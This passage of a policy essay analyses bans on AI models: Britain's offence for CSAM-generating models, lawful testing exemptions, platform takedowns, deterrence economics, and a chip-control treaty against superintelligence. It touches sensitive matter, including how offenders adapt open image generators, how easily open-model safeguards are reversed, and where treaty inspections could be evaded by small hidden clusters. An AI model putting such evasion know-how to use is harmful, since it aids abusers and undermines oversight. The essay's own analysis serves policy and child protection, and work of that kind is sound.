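An offender may also combine several ordinary components, each made for an innocent reason, so that no single file is a CSAM generator. Section 72 covers things made or adapted for "facilitating" the creation of CSAM, which is broad enough to include a component built for that purpose but doesn't obviously cover one that an offender merely found useful. Investigators would have to work out what each file contributed, and researchers have not yet developed a reliable way to do that.

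These difficulties matter less when police also find the pictures, because they can charge the suspect under the existing law on images. The new offence adds most when there are no pictures, which is also when the model's purpose is usually hardest to prove. Sellers are an exception, because a seller has to tell customers what they are buying. His advertisement would be good evidence of the model's purpose even if he kept no pictures, and the Home Office says some offenders make significant profits from these models. People who share models openly on forums would be similarly exposed, but someone who trains an adapter for himself and tells nobody would be much harder to convict.

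### Testing without committing a crime

The ban on CSAM also makes it harder to tell which general-purpose models offenders could misuse, because a successful test would create an illegal picture. Kale and colleagues report that developers either test substitutes or avoid such testing. They also checked public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators and found that only those for two versions of OpenAI's Sora discussed CSAM. The other developers may have had safeguards they didn't describe.

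In their own experiment, Kale and colleagues tested whether a model could combine two things it had only seen separately, as it might combine ordinary pictures of children with adult pornography. As a substitute for that material, they trained small image generators on pictures of blonde people without glasses and of other people with glasses. When the training set included 750 pictures of people in glasses, about 0.1% of the generated pictures showed blonde people wearing glasses. With 1,000, it was 1.5%.

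This suggests that a developer could remove every abuse image from its training data and still release a model able to produce CSAM, but also that thoroughly removing one ingredient helps. Neither conclusion is certain, because results for hair and glasses may not carry over to CSAM, and large commercial generators learn from far more pictures. Researchers could settle the question only by testing with CSAM itself.

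Britain's planned testing exemption, in section 111 of the 2026 Act, can extend to possessing purpose-built generators, so that testers can study what offenders use. According to the AI Security Institute's page *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the government expects to approve only a small number of developers and child-protection groups, under strict conditions. The conditions are meant to prevent leaks and protect the testers' wellbeing.

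The IWF has offered to act as an independent tester. Hotlines are a sensible choice because their staff already handle CSAM lawfully and have no model to sell. Kale and colleagues want a similar exemption for vetted institutions in the United States, but warn that it would need careful rules against misuse and leakage.

A developer can test a model before releasing it, but can't test every adapter that strangers will later make for it. AISI acknowledges that checks on base models before release can't fully prevent misuse. In December, Thorn (2025) announced a protocol, written with AISI, that also covers hosting and moderation.

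### What platforms do

Some platforms have acted before any law required it. According to Thorn's *Annual Progress Report* (2025), Civitai, a site for sharing image models, removes models it confirms are problematic and adds their hashes to an internal list. It then blocks new uploads of the same files and searches its collection daily for other copies.

Civitai depends heavily on its users to find these models. By April 2025 it had received 13,156 reports about models that might break its child-safety rules. It asks anyone who reports a model to show that the model produced the offending picture. This protects uploaders from false accusations, but it is awkward when the picture may be illegal to possess. The site was not yet testing new models before hosting them, which it said could delay detection.

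Invoke blocks the models on Thorn's list in both its hosted service and the open-source version that people run themselves. It can count attempted misuse only on the hosted service, where it had reported 3,302 prompts to NCMEC.

Someone has to find a model before it can go on a list. Kale and colleagues point out that finding one can mean visiting dark-web sites devoted to abuse, which carries legal and psychological risks. With a shared list, companies at least don't each have to repeat that work.

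Platforms also remove models that the British offence would not cover. Civitai reported taking down 282 models because they were capable of producing CSAM, then restoring 15 after adding safeguards. A private site can reasonably act on evidence of capability alone, because an uploader whose model is removed can appeal or go elsewhere. A government that imprisoned people on the same evidence would punish some who intended no harm.

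### Does a purpose ban miss the source?

The Home Office says in its factsheet that the offence is aimed at people who optimise models for CSAM and won't criminalise AI developers. If an offender has a popular image generator and an adapter for making CSAM on his laptop, keeping the adapter would be a crime under section 72. Making the pictures is also a crime. The generator would remain lawful, even though the adapter is useless without it.

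Critics could fairly object that this doesn't address the source of the problem. Kale and colleagues say that most AI-generated abuse material, and most models optimised to produce it, derive from open-source models. The IWF calls such models the tool of choice for offenders, some of whom avoid hosted services because a company could trace them. Thorn found that in late 2024, the most popular base among dark-web offenders was an older, general-purpose generator. If police delete an adapter, its maker can train another on the same generator, so removing the generator might seem more efficient.

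Banning a popular image generator would be efficient only if the authorities could remove it, and many illustrators and hobbyists already have copies on their computers. The ban would also be hard to confine to one model. If a generator can produce CSAM by combining concepts that are harmless separately, a law against every generator with that ability could cover much of the industry.

Kale and colleagues regard misuse of open models as the most urgent problem, but even they don't propose banning open models. They want legal liability for people who intentionally develop or distribute models built to produce CSAM, which is close to what Britain has enacted. For developers of general-purpose models, they recommend lighter duties, such as assessing the risks to children before release and disclosing whether they filtered CSAM out of their training data. They concede that vague disclosure rules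 could produce vague disclosures. They also want research into models that resist harmful fine-tuning, because people can easily reverse existing safeguards in open models.

The objection is still a good argument for imposing those duties. A purpose ban punishes people who adapt a generator, but it gives the original developer no reason to make the adaptation harder. Developers are much easier to find than the people who misuse their models, and they can remove abuse images from the training data before releasing the weights. Such duties would do little about generators already in circulation, but they could make future ones less useful to offenders.

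A purpose ban is also hard to enforce against services whose owners never admit what they are for. Mai and colleagues cite an audit of 155 face-swapping services, in which 70% complied with requests to put a person's face on a nude body. Many of the owners could plausibly call their services entertainment, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that anyone had built them for abuse. Minnesota's approach works better for these services because the state can show what a service does without proving why its owner built it. The state can also test the service with pictures of consenting adults, which avoids creating CSAM.

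## How hard should each ban be enforced, and what would count as success?

Suppose the authorities remove 990 of the 1,000 copies of an adapter that makes abuse pictures of Olivia, the woman whose childhood images offenders have used for training. Ten people can still use it, but far fewer new pictures of her will appear, so the ban has done nearly all the good it could. If the file were instead a model that could help one person start an epidemic, nobody could call the ban a success without knowing who had the last ten copies.

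### When one copy is enough

The danger from a catastrophic model depends on whether any copy survives with somebody able to use it. If enforcement removes each copy with probability r, and the fate of one copy has no effect on the others, the chance that at least one of n copies survives is:

1 − rⁿ

If r is 0.99 and there are 1,000 copies, at least one copy will almost certainly survive. But a large model is of little use to people without the hardware to run it. If only 20 of the holders have that hardware, the chance that at least one of them keeps a copy is about 18%.

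| Chance of removing each copy | Average share of copies left | Chance that at least one of 1,000 survives | Chance that at least one of 20 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Almost 100% | 88% |
| 99% | 1% | Over 99.99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 63% | 2% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 10% | 0.2% |

Most of the benefit of removing CSAM comes from the first 90% of removals, whereas for a catastrophic model with 20 capable holders, most of it comes from the last 10%. Limiting the number of capable holders from the start also helps a great deal, so there is good reason to act before a developer publishes the weights.

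In practice, copies don't survive or disappear independently. If all 20 were on one army's closed network, the army would probably keep all of them or none. If there were a 99% chance that it gave them up, the chance that any copy survived would be 1%, compared with 18% if each copy independently had a 99% chance of being given up. But holders differ in how willing they are to comply, and those who most want a dangerous model are the least likely to surrender it. If 19 companies each had a 99.9% chance of complying and one army had a 10% chance, the chance that any copy survived would be about 90%.

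The number of capable holders can also grow. Anyone who keeps a copy can make more, and people who can't run the model today may be able to when hardware gets cheaper. With 200 capable holders instead of 20, the 18% becomes 87%.

Most people who hold a dangerous model would never misuse it, so a surviving copy need not lead to a catastrophe. If each of 1,000 holders had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%. With ten holders left, it would be 1%. Imperfect enforcement could therefore save a great many lives if the last ten holders were no more dangerous than the rest. But they probably would be more dangerous, because law-abiding people would delete their copies first. The developer's safeguards wouldn't stop them, since anyone with the weights can run the model without restrictions, as Just Security points out.

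Some very capable models already have many holders. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), independent measures place Kimi K3 within one generation of the leading American models. Moonshot published its weights 11 days after announcing it. If someone found a catastrophic use for Kimi K3 tomorrow, a ban would start with far more than 20 capable holders.

### What makes people obey

Economists often analyse punishment with a model from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. It treats breaking the law as an ordinary choice, which a person makes if he expects to gain more from it than from spending his time in some other way. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, punishment deters when:

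p × F > g

Here p is the chance of punishment, F is the size of the penalty and g is what the person gains from the offence.

Becker also asks how many offences a society should permit. Catching people is expensive. In 1965 American governments spent an average of about $500 on each reported case of seven serious crimes, including robbery and burglary. The best level of enforcement minimises the combined cost of crime, policing and punishment, which usually means some offences will remain. This approach makes sense for banned models unless a single offence could be catastrophic.

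In the formula, a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters as well as a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $10,000 fine, which implies that a government could save money by catching few people and punishing them harshly. The evidence suggests that this would work badly. *Deterrence*, Nagin's review of the research, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment.

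Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a similar group with one such conviction, but the cost of imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Young people in Florida did not commit noticeably fewer crimes once they turned 18 and faced adult penalties. But when police roughly doubled their patrols at places with a lot of crime, calls about crime fell by 6% to 13%. The threat of a short jail term also worked well on people who hadn't paid their fines, because they knew it was imminent.

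The research company NSI (2024) gives a similar ranking, with likelihood of punishment first, speed second and severity last. The US National Institute of Justice agrees in *Five Things About Deterrence*, but that document summarises an earlier essay by Nagin, so it adds little independent support.

None of these studies tested a ban on files. Most concern crimes that a passing officer might see, but people download models in private. In September 1944 German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force, and robberies rose sharply while fraud changed much less. A passing officer is unlikely to see someone keeping a banned model, just as with fraud, so extra police might deter it less than they deter robbery.

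If a hobbyist values a banned chatbot at $300 a year and police catch one such user in 10,000 each year, the penalty would have to cost him the equivalent of more than $3 million to deter him. That would be ruinous for someone who only ran a chatbot, and Nagin's evidence gives little reason to expect it to work. Making the model hard to find would be cheaper and fairer.

An offender with a CSAM generator has reason to fear arrest itself, because he could lose his family, friends and job before any court sentenced him. Someone who wants to start an epidemic and expects to die in it may not fear any penalty, so the state has to keep the model, or the other things he needs, away from him.

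Companies are easier to deter, because regulators can raise the chance of punishment at several stages. If a regulator noticed 60% of offences, pursued half of those and won 80% of its cases, the chance of punishment would be 24%. A company that saved $2 million by using a banned model would have to expect a fine above $8.3 million to be deterred. If the regulator noticed 90% of offences, a fine above $5.6 million would be enough. Nagin's evidence favours noticing more offences, since it is almost entirely about the chance of getting caught and covers little of what happens afterwards.

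No court can imprison a state, so deterring one depends heavily on what its leaders expect to gain. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers leaders who see a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. It acknowledges that some government might take that gamble, but argues that the real odds make it close to suicidal and that leaders who understood this would have much less reason to break a treaty. This understanding could be the most effective deterrent, but it works only on governments that accept a disputed prediction.

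*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on sabotage instead. If one country tried to dominate through AI, its rivals could disrupt the project with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Leaders who expected this would have little to gain from trying. The paper calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the AI powers. To keep it stable, governments would build data centres far from cities and make clear in advance how they would escalate.

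A government could still start a war by sabotaging an ordinary data centre that it mistook for a bid for dominance. Sabotage can interrupt training only while a project depends on machines that rivals can reach, and it can't retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Hendrycks and colleagues propose keeping powerful models from terrorists by protecting the weights from theft and tracking the most advanced chips.

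### A treaty that controls chips

Scher and colleagues extend the argument about a single surviving copy to the building of new models. They compare their draft agreement with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which probably limited the number of nuclear states but did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring the bomb. They would consider a similar record on superintelligence a failure because they think one such system could destroy humanity.

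Countries that joined the agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would have to submit their code and data for review, use only approved methods and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Models that existed before the agreement would have a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training.

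By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main limit, and many had published the weights. The draft agreement doesn't try to recall them. Scher and colleagues think that stopping people from using weights that are already public is "not feasible", but that governments could prevent large modifications. Airbnb could therefore keep running Qwen and make small changes to it. The agreement also wouldn't affect CSAM adapters, so it couldn't replace a purpose ban.

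MIRI chose to control chips because they can only be made in factories, whereas models can be copied in minutes, which makes software much harder to monitor. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential to the process. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier draft, Scher (2025) guesses that about three factories produce the main component. Inspectors could track every chip that left those factories.

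Governments would also have to find the chips people already own. Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared facility. The eight-chip server that can barely hold Kimi K3 would probably need monitoring, but the four linked Mac Studios would not. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so breaking the main limit with a smaller system would be impractical.

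Inspectors would watch the declared facilities with cameras and measure their power use. They could also rerun samples of the work operators reported to check that the reports were true. Another option is to slow the connections between groups of chips. With current methods, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so slow connections would hamper training while leaving ordinary use possible.

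The draft concentrates on training because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The number of operations used in training is a crude proxy for danger, but inspectors can measure it. Waiting for proof of danger would make enforcement harder, since governments would have to monitor what people did with the finished model. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to require such monitoring. Models have improved greatly since then, so governments would need to reassess this before signing.

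A fixed limit would also weaken as methods improved. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would fall under the 10²⁴ limit in a little over four years. The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. Without such a ban, Scher and colleagues expect home computers to become dangerous eventually. They doubt governments could monitor home computers and think trying to would be morally undesirable.

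Each country would set its own penalties for banned research. According to the draft's notes, these may need to be severe, but the notes also cite a programme that paid Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work after the Cold War. In Becker's terms, well-paid legal work makes obeying the law more attractive. If a state persisted in building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, launch limited cyber or military attacks.

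### Could the treaty work, and who would control it?

Large data centres are easy to find. Scher notes that one H100 uses about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a sizeable town. Scher and colleagues think 10,000 chips are probably still easy to find, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Those smaller groups could break the rules quickly. By the draft's figures, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues allow for this by setting the limit below the level they expect to be dangerous. The same cluster would need more than three years to perform 10²⁶ operations, which would give inspectors and whistleblowers time to discover it. But the safety margin would shrink if researchers secretly found better methods, and Scher calls verification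 of the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

The history of weapons treaties supports both sides. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, and a government that expected AI to bring it military dominance would have an even stronger motive to cheat. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and tested a bomb in 2006. Critics can call that a failure, though supporters can reply that the treaty may have helped delay the bomb by two decades. For Scher and colleagues, 20 years might be enough to learn how to build superintelligence safely.

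A partial agreement would gain much less time. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

The economic cost is another obstacle. Scher contrasts AI with the ozone-depleting chemicals that governments agreed to phase out in 1987. The market for those chemicals was worth around $10 billion, whereas Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in August 2025. A market's size and a company's value aren't directly comparable, but companies and investors would clearly have far more to lose from a halt to AI than they did from that phase-out.

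Just Security partly supports the emphasis on hardware. It says export controls still impose real costs and delays in chipmaking equipment but are unlikely to succeed against innovation that spreads through open weights. It also doubts that such controls can determine which country leads in AI, though the draft agreement is meant to stop the race, not to help any country win it.

Even a workable system might give somebody too much power. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, raised this objection to a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public supported it. According to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Ball believed that stopping superintelligence would require a "global organization with essentially unchecked power". He thought this would be worse than the danger from superintelligence,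 and he didn't see how existing research could continue under such a ban.

One reply was that countries already ban unsafe technologies without creating an all-powerful body. The physicist Max Tegmark said that campaigners could rightly demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour was far easier to put into practice. He had a point, because inspectors can see a child in a factory more easily than they can tell what a computer is doing.

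Scher and colleagues accept that their system could help an authoritarian government, but they argue that the present course is more dangerous because between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. Their draft also restricts its own officials. The United States and China would each have a veto, and the head of the technical body could tighten a limit alone only in an emergency, and only for 30 days.

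The vetoes would protect the two powers from each other, but other members would have no vote on the council unless those two admitted them. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A researcher who miscalculated the size of a training run would therefore be suspected of trying to build something that could destroy humanity. Governments should remove that presumption, since they could still enforce the limits without it.

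### How much force each ban can justify

The right amount of force depends on what a ban is trying to prevent and whether the measure would prevent it.

| Measure | Purpose ban: CSAM generators | Origin ban: models from a named country | Capability ban: models that could cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement rules | Of little use, since offenders don't sell to governments | Yes, as the first step | Useful but far too weak alone |
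| Orders to model libraries and cloud companies | Yes | Only with evidence that a particular model is dangerous | Yes, preferably before release |
| Prison for possession | Yes, for people who know what they have | No | Only for people who knowingly keep a model that was never public and that few may lawfully hold |
| Compulsory scanning | Public uploads only, with human review | No | Public uploads only |
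| Inspection of chips and data centres | No, because an adapter needs neither | No | Yes, if the leading AI powers agree |
| Cost of too much force | Innocent people go to prison and families lose their privacy | Businesses lose useful tools and foreign customers lose trust | Governments gain dangerous powers and people lose the benefits of better AI |
| Cost of too little force | Offenders make more abuse images, some of real children | Important systems may depend on an insecure or hostile supplier | A single user or system may cause irreversible harm |

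A ban on AI models made to generate CSAM can justify prison sentences but not a search of every phone, because police can investigate people who sell or share those models without treating everyone else as a suspect.

Governments should enforce an origin ban with the most restraint, because a model's nationality is weak evidence of danger. The Fable order also shows that overreach can backfire. According to Lawfare, customers' loss of trust outlasted the order. A Japanese laboratory advertised a new model as offering frontier capability "without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir urged its customers to use open weights so that they could control their own fate. By giving people a reason to distrust American closed models, a government could push them toward the Chinese open models it wants them to avoid.

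A capability ban could justify the most intrusive inspections while leaving most individuals alone. Inspectors would spend their time at chip factories and large data centres, where a violation could do the most harm and few members of the public keep anything private.

### When grave harm and lawful use conflict

The hardest case would be a model that thousands of people already used lawfully when someone discovered it could help make a biological weapon. The possible death toll would be a reason to use much more force than any government uses against CSAM, but the model's lawful uses and honest disagreement about how dangerous it was would be reasons to use less.

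A government should estimate how much each measure would reduce the risk, as well as how terrible the disaster would be. Expected deaths alone could seem to justify almost anything, including measures that would achieve nothing. A 10% chance of killing all eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths, and even a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000.

If 1,000 people could run the model, raising the removal rate from 90% to 95% would cut the average number of remaining holders from 100 to 50. That would halve the danger if all holders were equally dangerous. But if police raised the rate by searching homes, most of the extra copies they removed would probably belong to harmless users, while a terrorist would have had plenty of warning to hide his. The searches would intrude on many people and reduce the danger by much less than half.

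A government could do more at places that a terrorist can't easily avoid. Model libraries and cloud companies could remove the model immediately. Companies that make DNA to order could screen for the sequences of known pathogens, as some already do, since a person with a recipe still needs materials. Health agencies could stockpile protective equipment and prepare vaccines. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can always keep up, and they name biological weapons as a possible case where attack takes few resources and defence is infeasibly difficult. This is a good argument for preventing the release of another such model, but it doesn't make searching homes for copies of one already released any more effective.

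Disagreement about the danger should also affect how long a measure lasts. An emergency order to a few companies could expire after 90 days unless the government published its evidence and persuaded a court to renew it. Officials could keep dangerous details secret, but they should let independent testers check them. The draft agreement provides for a review every three years and lets a member withdraw with a year's notice. Governments are more likely to join a treaty they know they can leave, though supporters of a long halt may find these terms too lenient.

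### How to tell whether a ban is working

A purpose ban succeeds if fewer people can make abuse images and fewer victims appear in them. Trained investigators could measure this by recording how long they take to find a working generator and how long it stays online after they report it. Police could also count the identifiable victims in newly generated images on seized devices. Progress on these measures would be worthwhile even if some adapters kept circulating for years.

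An origin ban should have a narrower goal, such as ensuring that no power station depends on a model its operator can't inspect or replace. A regulator could ask operators to switch models during an exercise and time the switch. The number of Americans who downloaded Qwen that month would be a poor measure of the power grid's safety.

Success is hardest to see with a capability ban. If the chance of a disaster without any ban were 5% a year, there would still be a 77% chance of five years without one, so a government could easily take credit for luck. It should instead measure how much time the ban gains, by comparing when closed and open models first reach a dangerous ability. It should also check whether anyone uses that time to improve defences.

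It should also test its own enforcement. Officials could upload harmless files marked as banned and see whether libraries blocked them, or ask a team to hide a small cluster of chips from inspectors. The results would give an estimate of r, the removal rate in the survival formula, although real offenders may hide better than the testers. If libraries blocked 300 test files out of 300, their true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. They would have to block about 3,000 in a row to show, with the same confidence, that they missed no more than one in a thousand.
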